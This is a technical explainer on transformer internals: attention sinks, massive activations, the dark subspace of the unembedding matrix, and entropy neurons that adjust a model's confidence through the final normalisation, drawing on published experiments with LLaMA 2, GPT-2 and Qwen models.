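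Cancedda suggests that the repetition comes from over-copying. Many attention heads copy material from earlier tokens, and a head that can't switch off keeps copying when it shouldn't. The samples fit this explanation, but repetition alone is weak evidence of a broken sink, because the random filter also sent the model into a loop in the grizzly example, where it repeated "What is the most beautiful thing that has ever been?" The filters differ more clearly at 5%. After layer 3, the random filter left mostly readable text about the tuatara, while the doubly dark filter produced strings of digits.

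Some samples don't fit this explanation well. The doubly dark filter also caused loops when applied after layers 1 and 2, before the sink vector exists in the 13B model. Perhaps the layer 3 MLP needs some earlier dark signal at BOS before it writes the vector. But these are single samples, and the model picks its words partly at random, so the loops may be due to chance.

He also proposed a practical use called *spectral compression*. One could rotate the residual stream so that its coordinates line up with the singular vectors of W_U, then cut the coordinates with small singular values, except those needed for the sink. Later results also support keeping the darkest band, but for a reason unrelated to sinks. Xu truncated only the unembedding matrix, which is applied after all attention has been computed. In all ten models, removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised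 the loss more than removing equally many random ones. With 20% of directions removed, the loss was 0.11 to 1.24 higher than under random removal. Removing directions chosen by their estimated effect on the prediction instead gave a lower loss than random removal.

### How far the conclusion reaches

All of Cancedda's experiments use LLaMA 2 models before instruction tuning, and he says that other models may form sinks differently or not need them. The sink vector is dark to the unembedding in the 7B, 13B and 70B models, but dark to the embedding only in the 7B and 13B models. The doubly dark filter deletes only what is dark to both matrices, so it should leave most of the 70B vector in place. The 70B model also differs in building the vector in two steps, with MLPs at layers 2 and 8.

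The 13B model also happened to suit the swap because only its first token has extreme values. Sun and colleagues found that in the 7B model, the first full stop or line break has them too, and also draws a lot of attention. Because that token's position differs between prompts, exchanging dark components position by position would move its sink vector to a different token, so the swap would no longer leave the sinks unchanged.

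The prompts average only about 33 tokens, which limits what the results can show about the hypothesis that Cancedda gave up. A feature that helps a model keep track of a document over thousands of tokens has little effect in a text of two sentences, so a test on such texts would probably miss it. The code samples are longer, but still only about 125 tokens. The results are therefore evidence against a *large* role for long-range features in short texts, but they leave the original hypothesis more or less untested for long ones.

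Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide large increases on a few of them. If a change added 3 to the loss on one token in a hundred, the average would rise by only 0.03. A model could therefore lose a specialised ability without a visible change in a loss map. In 2026, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* reported such a case in newer models. Swapping dark components while leaving BOS untouched barely changed the average loss in most layers but impaired copying.

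Losing sinks cannot explain all of the damage. No attention heads remain after the final layer, so deleting dark components there should be harmless if sinks were their only use. But Xu points out that in the final-layer rows of Cancedda's own loss maps, deleting the dark band raises the loss more than deleting equally many random directions. Those deletions, too, matched only the number of directions, but Xu found the same at equal length in other models, where dark directions help to separate the leading candidates for the next token. It is therefore fair to call sinks the "primary function" of the dark subspace in the early and middle layers of LLaMA 2, but not its only function.

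### Other tokens that attract attention

In the 13B model, a few tokens besides BOS receive attention from many of the tokens that follow them. They appear as bright vertical stripes on an attention map with one column per attended token, and Cancedda calls these stripes *attention bars*. He suspected that these tokens had states similar to that of BOS and served as additional sinks.

To check, he selected tokens that received attention both heavily and evenly. At a given layer, a token qualified if the average attention from later tokens was above 0.018 and the variance was below 0.01. He set these thresholds by hand to pick out most of the visible bars, and he excluded BOS, the last four tokens of each prompt and layers 0 to 3. Of the 404,748 remaining combinations of token and layer, 12,236 (3%) qualified. BOS receives so much attention that an average of 1.8% stands out among the other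 tokens, even though an even split in a 33-token prompt would give each visible token at least 3%.

As Cancedda expected, the heavily attended tokens had unusually large dark components. From about layer 13 onwards, their U-dark ratio rose well above the average for tokens in general, which stayed below 0.75. Contrary to his expectation, their states did not resemble the BOS state. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was close to zero and hardly different from that of other tokens. The heavily attended tokens seem to occupy a different part of the dark subspace from BOS. Cancedda left open whether they are sinks of another kind or do something else, and suggested dividing the dark subspace into finer bands to find out.

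*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens other than BOS that become weaker sinks, mostly in the middle layers, and remain sinks for a varying number of layers. Particular MLPs cause this by mapping the token's state to a vector that points in the direction of the main sink at that layer. The longer the vector, the more attention the token attracts and the more layers it remains a sink. The main sink weakens in the same middle layers.

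Cancedda looked for alignment with the main sink and didn't find it. The two results may still be compatible, because he reported averages over thousands of cases. If one in twenty of his selected tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with BOS and the rest had zero, the average would be 0.045, which is hard to tell from zero. His bars could be a mixture of a few real sinks and many tokens that attract attention for some other reason. The choice of model may also matter, since the 7B model has a second token with extreme values like those at BOS and the 13B model doesn't.

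## How do massive activations turn a token into an attention sink?

Massive activations give a token almost the same internal state in every text, and attention heads can learn to detect that state. An early MLP block writes a few very large values into the token's vector. The normalisation before each later block then shrinks the vector's other values to almost nothing, so the token's key is nearly constant in every head. When a head has no useful information to retrieve, it can match this key and attend to the token.

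Researchers disagree about what triggers the enormous numbers. Newer experiments also show that a model can have sinks without them.

### A few enormous numbers

Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. On short texts, LLaMA 2 7B has at most four such values among roughly 40,000:

| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median |
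|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,014.5; 467.8 | 0.3 |

Within one model, massive activations always appear in the same few coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA 2 7B. In GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 13B, they occur only at the first token, but in Mistral-7B and LLaMA 2 70B they also occur at punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "from".

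Zeroing the massive activations severely degrades LLaMA 2 13B and makes the 7B model's perplexity infinite. But when Sun, Chen and colleagues fixed each activation at its average over 100 texts, perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 in the 7B model and 4.88 in the 13B model, and average accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. So the models need these activations but do not use their exact size to store anything about the text. In this respect the activations work like a bias, the constant b in a layer that computes Wx + b.

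The experiment fixed the size of the values but not their position. In the 7B model, their position partly depends on where the first full stop or line break falls.

### Rise, plateau and fall

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest values through the layers of LLaMA and Qwen models. They call the tokens where these values appear *spike tokens* and the coordinates *spike channels*. In every model they studied, the values rise sharply in one or two early blocks, stay level through most of the network, and drop sharply near the end.

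The activation plateaus because blocks only add to the residual stream, so a value of 2,500 stays until some block adds about −2,500. The middle blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks add nearly the same numbers with the opposite sign.

In LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, the spikes come from the same early MLPs that Cancedda found writing the dark vector at the BOS token. In Qwen3-8B, the spike comes a little later, from the MLP in the seventh of 36 layers.

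### How an MLP produces a spike

The MLPs in these models use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the same input:

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

Here x is the normalised state, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Hidden unit i uses row i of W_gate, written g_i, and row i of W_up, written u_i. When g_i · x is large and positive, the unit computes roughly (g_i · x)(u_i · x). In a few units of the spike-producing MLP, the two rows point in nearly the same direction, so this product is roughly proportional to the square of g_i · x. W_down also has unusually large entries that carry the output of these units into the spike channels.

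If SiLU leaves its input unchanged, output coordinate k has the quadratic form

y_k = xᵀ S_k x

where the symmetric matrix S_k combines the three weight matrices. For most coordinates, no eigenvalue of S_k stands out. For a spike channel, one eigenvalue λ_k is orders of magnitude larger than the others, and only its eigenvector s, of length one, matters much:

y_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

RMSNorm gives x a length of √d. With θ for the angle between s and x, the dot product s · x is √d cos θ, and therefore

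y_k ≈ λ_k d cos² θ

(The last line of the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* has λ_k √d cos θ instead, which omits the square.)

For LLaMA 2 7B, d is 4,096. A vector in a random direction has an average cos² θ of 1/4,096, which gives an output of about λ_k. A vector at 60 degrees to s has a cos² θ of 1/4, which gives 1,024 λ_k. The same weights can therefore produce an output about a thousand times larger for a few tokens than for most others.

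The spike channels share nearly the same s, so they all become large together, in a fixed ratio set by the eigenvalues. The four values for LLaMA 2 7B in the table fit this well, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477.

SwiGLU makes this easier but isn't essential. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models that used other blocks instead. With the older GeLU design, the largest activation reached 3,369, close to the SwiGLU model's 3,818. It reached only 688 with purely linear blocks and 637 with attention blocks alone, because the values then had to build up over several layers.

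### Why almost any first token spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary at the first position. In LLaMA 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens became spike tokens, and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested this way. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions, so whether a token spikes depends far more on its position than on which token it is.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head, whatever the queries and keys are. Each head therefore multiplies the token's normalised state by the head's own value and output matrices, and summing over the heads makes the attention block one fixed linear map. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map turns the state towards the trigger direction s. At later positions, the block also mixes in other tokens, so the result depends on the preceding text.

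A linear map can send nearly all 32,000 embeddings in the same direction, s, only if they share some component that the map stretches towards s. The exceptions fit this explanation, since they are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings have hardly moved from their random starting values, so they may never have acquired the shared component.

Full stops and line breaks reach the same state in a different way. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned gains of the early normalisation, which gives their normalised states unusually large norms. Heads at these positions then attend mostly to the token itself, as they do at the first position, and the same fixed map applies.

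### From a spike to a fixed key

The next attention block reads the state through RMSNorm, and here a spike token loses almost everything that distinguished it. Take the four values for LLaMA 2 7B again, and suppose the larger pair belongs to the first token and the smaller pair to a full stop. RMSNorm divides the first state by about 47.6 and the second by about 14.6 (leaving out the learned gains and the signs):

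| Entry | First token | After RMSNorm | Full stop | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger spike | 2,622 | 55.1 | 802 | 55.0 |
| Smaller spike | 1,547 | 32.5 | 477 | 32.7 |
| Typical other entry | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.014 |

One spike is three times the size of the other, yet the two normalised vectors are almost identical. The entries that hold everything else about the two tokens are now too small to matter. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same thing in the real states of LLaMA 2 7B. The vectors of different spike tokens vary before the spike, and their cosine similarities approach 1 afterwards.

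A head computes its key from this vector. Since only the spike channels are large, the key is a weighted sum of just the few vectors that the key matrix assigns to those channels, with nearly constant weights. So the head sees practically the same key at every spike token in every text. (The analysis leaves out positional encoding, which also rotates keys according to their position.)

Whether the head has a sink then depends on its queries. In a sink head, ordinary queries lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In other heads they don't, and attention depends on the tokens' content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional maps of one head of each kind, but the maps hardly prove it. The attention scores in Sun, Chen and colleagues' study support it more broadly. After the spikes appear, scores tend to be negative between ordinary tokens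 but slightly positive from ordinary tokens to spike tokens.

A fixed key makes the sink a default that gets most of the attention when no other token matches the head's query. Suppose the sink scores 1 and each of 99 other tokens scores −6. The sink then gets 92% of the attention. If one of the others is a name that matches the query, and its score rises to 5, that token gets 98% and the sink gets about 2%.

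The timing also fits. In LLaMA 2 7B, attention concentrates on the spike tokens starting in the layer right after the massive activations appear.

The value vectors of spike tokens are nearly constant for the same reason their keys are. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the spike tokens' contribution to the attention output was almost the same at every position. They concluded that the model uses these tokens to add a bias to its attention output.

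If so, a model with a built-in bias shouldn't need massive activations. To test this, they trained a GPT-2 model with an extra key and value in every head, both learned directly and belonging to no token. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2. A third model, with a learnable sink token at the start of the text, still developed them. This makes sense, since a sink token still has to pass through the layers to acquire its special key.

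### Rival accounts of the origin

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations to a single layer in each model, mainly using Qwen3-4B. At layer 7 of that model, the normalisation before the MLP gives the first token a much longer vector than the others, because that token's state is concentrated in coordinates with large learned gains. The MLP then produces most of the amplification.

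This differs less from the quadratic account than it may seem, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the gains into the weight matrices, so an effect of the gains would show up in S_k. The claim about a *single* layer is harder to defend. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found that MLPs in the fourth and fifth layers both write the spike, and LLaMA 2 70B also builds its sink vector in two steps.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, object more directly. They write that an earlier explanation rests on an assumption that is valid for only a few models. The explanation they mean is the quadratic one from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, and the assumption is that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged at spike tokens. They checked this in six models by comparing the vectors before and after SiLU. If the assumption held exactly, both numbers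 would be 1:

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues accept only LLaMA-2-7B as an approximate fit, and the two Qwen-based models at the bottom clearly don't fit. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the details only for LLaMA-2-7B and noted that they differ in other models. The growth is also still quadratic without the assumption, as long as SiLU passes on the few hidden units that write the spike. SiLU can zero thousands of other units, which lowers both numbers, without changing this.

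Mao and colleagues derive quadratic growth. They describe the trigger as a single coordinate of the MLP's input, the *gating channel*. When its value x is large enough and has the right sign, the MLP's output approaches x² times a fixed combination of columns of W_down. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column dominates this combination, and that column already has the shape of a massive activation, with a few large entries and many tiny ones. In one example, this model's gating channel, number 894, was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four.

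They then fed this MLP random vectors. Moving the largest entry to channel 894 produced massive activations, while moving it to either of two other channels did not. A large value in that channel is therefore enough to cause a spike, at least in random vectors.

It is less clear whether a real first token needs the large value. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The average was 0.89 with the natural value and stayed there at every setting down to −2.5. It fell to 0.46 only at about −7.5, and it cannot reach zero because the first token always attends entirely to itself. So the first token remained a full sink even with values that are ordinary at other tokens. Either other parts of its state also trigger the spike, or the sink doesn't need a spike of the usual size.

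The two accounts may well describe the same thing. If the trigger direction s points mostly along one coordinate axis, "the state is aligned with s" and "the gating channel is large" mean nearly the same thing. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar chain in general terms, where outlier weights in W_down create outlier activations that align queries and keys and so create the sink.

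None of this explains why training produces such weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) presents the process as starting by chance and then growing because of weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's weights during training. That seems at odds with an experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which switching weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. The choice of optimiser may matter too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers after its developers replaced Adam, the standard optimiser, with one chosen not to favour individual coordinates.

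### Can a model have sinks without spikes?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained LLaMA-style 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. Their *sink ratio* is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The "spike" is the largest activation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
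|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, normalising queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

*Pre-norm*, which LLaMA 2 uses, normalises only each block's input. *Sandwich norm* also normalises the block's output, so no single block can add a huge vector. *DynamicTanh* replaces the normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately. One huge entry no longer shrinks all the others, so a spike can't produce the sparse constant vector.

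Sinks still form under all three changes, and with DynamicTanh they are more common than before. So models can form sinks without spikes of the usual size and without worse perplexity. Sandwich norm only weakens the spikes, since a value of 520 is still large. In the DynamicTanh model, the first token still serves as the sink, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues say only that the model does this through "alternative strategies".

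This is consistent with the damage from zeroing the spikes in a trained pre-norm model, because hundreds of its heads already depend on the fixed key and the model fails when that key disappears. A model that never had spikes doesn't depend on them, since it learns another way to mark its sink during training.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) argues that massive activations are not a mere side effect of the architecture. It tests the idea that they arise because the residual stream serves too many purposes at once. Models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for decoding their answers. The outlier at the first token reappeared inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. The paper takes this as evidence that the activations have a function. This result is compatible with the effect of changing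 the normalisation if the function is to mark a sink in a pre-norm model. An extra channel does not remove the need to mark a sink, whereas a different normalisation changes how the model can do so.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* suppressed massive activations entirely and found that removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. This suggests that massive activations partly serve to stop that vector from adding unwanted content to other positions when heads attend to the token. If the vector is gone, heads can use the token as a sink without a massive activation.

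The size of the spikes also varies independently of the sinks in ordinary pre-norm models. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training data to 200 billion tokens, the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3% while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. Normalisation makes this unsurprising, because once the spike channels dominate the vector, making them larger hardly changes the normalised result.

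Sinks do seem to need attention heads with large enough keys. The sink ratio rose steadily from 4.1% with 8-entry keys to 46.0% with 128-entry keys. Larger keys make it easier to separate the sink's key from all the others.

### Giving the heads an off switch

If heads use sinks because they can't switch off, a real switch should make the sinks unnecessary. *Gated attention* provides one. It multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current hidden state, so a factor near zero silences the head wherever its attention goes. Qiu and colleagues had reported in 2025 that such gates reduce both sinks and massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several versions in their 7B setup:

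| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per head, depends on current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One per output channel, depends on current state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One for all heads together, depends on current state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Depends on position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |

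Sinks nearly vanish only when each head has its own gate and that gate can respond to the text. A gate that is the same for every input can't turn a head off when its information isn't needed, and it leaves the sinks almost intact. A gate shared by all heads can't turn off one head while leaving another on, and it removes only about a third of the sinks.

### What are sinks for?

The gating experiment is the best evidence for the no-op account, in which sinks let a head contribute nothing. In other accounts sinks do more than that, and some of these accounts are compatible with the no-op account.

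Barbero and colleagues argued in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks guard against *over-mixing*. Attention adds averages of other tokens' states to each token's state. Over dozens of layers, this can make the states more and more alike, until it is no longer clear which information came from which token. A head that attends to the sink keeps the states distinct. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the rest. This complements the no-op account by giving a reason why no-ops are useful. It also implies that no-ops should help even when the unneeded information would not harm the prediction of the next word, because less averaging keeps the states distinct.

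Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that sinks have a more specific purpose, which is to bias heads towards nearby text. In their models, sink heads otherwise attend mostly to tokens close to the query. Such a head can ignore distant tokens by putting its leftover attention on the first token. To test this, they computed the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, which excluded predictions made from a short context. The sink ratio fell to 13.0%, although the largest activation rose to 38,470.

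They conclude that short contexts produce sinks. But they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and these models had never been trained to predict anything at such early positions, so the heads may behave differently there than after 2,000 tokens. The result shows huge spikes don't guarantee sinks in short texts, but it is weaker evidence about what sinks do in long ones.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan proposed in 2025 that sinks tag tokens, in a process they call "catch, tag, release". Tokens that attend to the same sink receive the same vector from it and carry it along as a label that later heads can use to find them. This conflicts with the no-op account, because a label must be large enough for later heads to read. It also fits spike tokens rather poorly. If normalisation makes them nearly identical, a head receives nearly the same vector from each, so the label can't show which one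 a token attended to. Weaker sinks that keep more of their own content would be better suited to tagging.

The attention bars in LLaMA 2 13B may be sinks of that kind. The tokens at these bars don't have states like that of BOS, as ordinary spike tokens would, so massive activations probably don't draw attention to them.

Different accounts may hold for different heads or sinks. But for the first token in a pre-norm model, the no-op account explains the most, because it predicts most directly which gates remove sinks.

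### Are the spike channels dark?

The spike channels don't necessarily lie in the dark subspace, even though the BOS vector in LLaMA 2 13B is almost entirely dark and has two huge coordinates. Each spike channel is a single coordinate axis, while the singular vectors that span the dark subspace generally mix many coordinates.

The overlap is easy to define. If v_j are the right singular vectors of W_U, the dark share of coordinate i is

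Σ_j (v_j)_i²

summed over the dark directions only. A share of 1 means that the whole coordinate axis lies in the dark subspace. The average over all coordinates is 5%, since the dark subspace contains 5% of the directions, so a share near 5% would mean no special connection. Computing this requires only the model's weights. Even so, searches have turned up no published measurement for spike channels, and the link rests on inference.

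For LLaMA 2 13B, the inference that the massive activations are mostly dark is fairly strong. The same MLP writes both the dark vector and the massive activations. The two spike channels have values of 1,264 and 781, while the next largest value in the hidden state is 51, so these two channels must account for most of the vector's length. If the vector is almost entirely dark, most of what the two channels contain must be dark too.

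Strictly, this applies only to the two channels combined at their usual ratio of 1,264 to 781. The unembedding might respond to each channel separately, with the two responses cancelling at that ratio. That seems unlikely, but training could in principle have produced it, because the ratio hardly varies between texts.

There is less evidence for other models, and a large coordinate is not always dark. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines coordinates with extreme values in the last layer of language models and finds that they directly affect the output by favouring frequent words as predictions. These coordinates are not massive activations, which the paper did not find in the last layer.

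Spike channels also don't strictly have to be dark, because late blocks cancel the spikes before the model makes its prediction. But the cancellation would have to be precise. If a block removed 99% of a value of 2,500, the remaining 25 would still be more than 100 times the median entry. Such leftovers would be harmless if the unembedding responded only weakly to them, so training may favor spikes in dark directions.

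In a middle layer, the logit lens readout at a spike token is uninformative whether or not the spike channels are dark. If they are dark, the normalised state hardly changes any logit, so the lens shows a nearly flat distribution. If they are visible, the lens shows roughly the same words at every spike token in every text, because the normalised vector is always the same.

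## How can a signal that moves no logit change the model's confidence?

The dark vector at the BOS token affects the output because later layers read it. No later layer reads a dark signal written by the last layer, but the signal can still affect the output through the final normalisation. A large dark component makes the state vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks all the visible components. This moves the logits closer together, which makes the model less confident without changing its most likely word.

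### A longer state gives a flatter prediction

The toy vocabulary of three tokens shows the size of the effect once the final normalisation is included. RMSNorm, without learned gains, divides the state (3, 0, 4) by √(25/3), or 2.89. Without the dark third entry, the divisor would be √(9/3), or 1.73:

| State | Divisor | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 1.73 | 1.73, 0, −1.73 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.03 |
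| (3, 0, 4) | 2.89 | 1.05, 0, −1.04 | 0.68, 0.24, 0.08 |

A's probability falls by 15 points, but A is still the most likely token. *Entropy*, −Σ p_t ln p_t, is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and at most 1.10 when there are three tokens. Here it rises from 0.53 to 0.81.

In general, a state with U-dark ratio r is √(1 + r²) times as long as its visible part, so the dark component divides the visible logits by that factor. In the toy case, the factor is 5/3, which has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature from 1 to about 1.67. The order of the logits doesn't change, because they are all divided by the same positive number.

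The dark component shrinks the visible logits to a fraction √(1 − DMR²) of the size they would have without it, where DMR is the dark matter ratio. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* reports average final-layer ratios of 58% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77% in Qwen3-8B, which correspond to fractions of about 81% and 64%. This doesn't make the two models underconfident, because training has adapted their other weights to a normalization divisor of this size. Confidence changes when the dark component is larger or smaller than usual.

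A dark component that is always present also makes the divisor easier to adjust. Adding 0.3 to the third entry lengthens (3, 0, 0) by only 0.5% but lengthens (3, 0, 4) by 4.9%. Subtracting 0.3 from the third entry of (3, 0, 4) shortens the state by 4.7%. So a neuron that writes in a dark direction can lower confidence by adding to the existing component, or raise it by canceling part of that component.

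The logit lens applies the final normalisation, so a grid would show the flattening, with A at 68% instead of 83%. But it would not show the cause, because the state (3, 1.46, 0) also puts A at 68%, and that state has no dark component and a lower probability for A only because B has gained support.

Direct logit attribution is more misleading here because it holds the divisor fixed. It assigns the third entry a contribution of +0.01 to A's logit, although removing that entry would raise A's probability by 15 percentage points.

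### Large weights with little visible effect

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, noticed that some neurons in GPT-2 had unusually long output vectors that hardly interacted with the unembedding matrix. (A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. It multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.) Katz and Belinkov speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) independently found the same kind of neuron in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They named them *entropy neurons* because raising their activation changed the output's entropy more than raising the activation of other neurons did. It remained unclear how entropy neurons did this.

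Stolfo and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the last layer, where a neuron can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. For each neuron in GPT-2 Small, they compared its output vector w with every token's row of W_U. The variance of this comparison across the vocabulary shows how selectively the neuron favours some tokens over others:

LogitVar(w) = Var_t( (w_t · w) / (‖w_t‖ ‖w‖) )

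Most neurons with long output vectors push particular words up or down, so their effects vary widely across the vocabulary, but a few have almost no variance. Weight decay tends to shrink long vectors unless they help to lower the loss. Stolfo and colleagues therefore inferred that these few neurons are useful in a way that the projection onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal.

### Holding the divisor fixed

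To test whether the neurons work through the final normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss in two ways:

- The *total effect* is the average absolute change in loss when the normalisation responds as usual.
- The *direct effect* is the same average when the divisor stays at its original value.

If DE is the direct effect and TE the total effect, 1 − DE/TE estimates the share of the total effect that runs through the divisor. In the toy case, removing the third entry of (3, 0, 4) raises A's probability from 0.679 to 0.828. With the divisor held at 2.89, A's probability falls slightly, to 0.676. If A is the correct token, the loss changes by 0.198 when the divisor can change and by 0.004 when it is held fixed, so the estimated share is 98%.

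They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

All six neurons also write almost exclusively into the effective null space, spanned by the last dozen right singular vectors of W_U. This is less independent evidence, because selecting neurons for their weak effect on the logits will mostly find neurons that write in weak directions. But Stolfo and colleagues also checked the whole last layer and found that the neurons with the largest share of their output vector in the null space acted most strongly through the divisor.

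### Entropy neurons in other models

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in seven models, the largest of them LLaMA 2 7B. In that model, a group of last-layer neurons changes the entropy of the prediction but seldom changes which token is most likely. The divisor accounts for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model. In the Pythia models and Google's Gemma 2B, it accounts for only 30 to 40%, so most of the neurons' effect must come from changing logits directly.

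*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) applied similar selection criteria to the newer Llama-3-8B and estimated the effective null space at 96 of 4,096 dimensions. About ten of the 14,336 last-layer neurons (0.07%) qualified as entropy neurons. The paper is mainly about whether these neurons influence the choice between a fact in the prompt and a remembered one, which is a separate question from confidence.

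### Insurance against confident mistakes

Lower confidence raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is badly wrong. In the toy case, the dark entry raises the loss from 0.19 to 0.39 if A is the correct token and lowers it from 3.65 to 2.48 if C is correct.

Stolfo and colleagues saw this pattern in neuron 2378 of GPT-2 Small's last layer (11.2378). When they capped the neuron's activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but rose on tokens where it had confidently predicted something else. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activation limited the resulting spike in the loss. They call this function *hedging*. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA 2 7B behaves the same way.

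The neuron matters most when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues wrote out the same 100 tokens of web text twice. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small can predict each token by looking up what came next in the first copy, so its loss and entropy drop sharply. Several entropy neurons also change their activation substantially. Capping neuron 11.2378 at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy by up to a further 70%, so the neuron evidently keeps the model from becoming even more confident that the repetition will continue. Capping two other entropy neurons made the model slightly less confident.

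The same neuron also raises the entropy in natural text. In 1,000 texts where a sequence of six tokens occurred twice, capping it reduced the entropy by up to 20%. The 70% figure describes an extreme case, because an exact 100-token repetition is rare in ordinary writing.

Neuron 11.2870 acts mainly at the start of a repetition, when the model has the least evidence that the text is repeating. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later contains another "Mr.", the next word may well be a different name. The neuron raises the entropy there, making the model less certain of "Smith".

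### What switches the neurons on

*Induction heads* are attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether these heads activate the entropy neurons by forcing them to attend only to the first token, the attention sink, which effectively switches them off. Switching off a single head in layer 5 reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 during the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level in the first copy.

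The neuron's activation doesn't seem to depend on which token the head copied. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average output during repetitions, the activation stayed at about 8. They suggest that the head sends a general signal that a repetition is in progress. This signal cannot be enough by itself, because adding the same average output during the first copy hardly activated the neuron. For most of the entropy neurons, the signal also travels indirectly, through MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and a head in the last layer.

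Models also adjust their confidence through directions that the logit lens can show. When a model is unsure, its prediction tends to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that push the prediction towards or away from these frequencies by changing the logits. One of them moves the prediction closer to the real frequencies by making common tokens *less* likely, because the model tends to overpredict them. Direct logit attribution can detect these neurons, but it misses most of an entropy neuron's effect.

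### Removing the normalisation altogether

If entropy neurons work through the divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor never changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced one LayerNorm at a time with division by a fixed number, close to that LayerNorm's previous average divisor, and briefly retrained the model after each replacement. They confirmed that the "confidence neurons" are inactive in these models.

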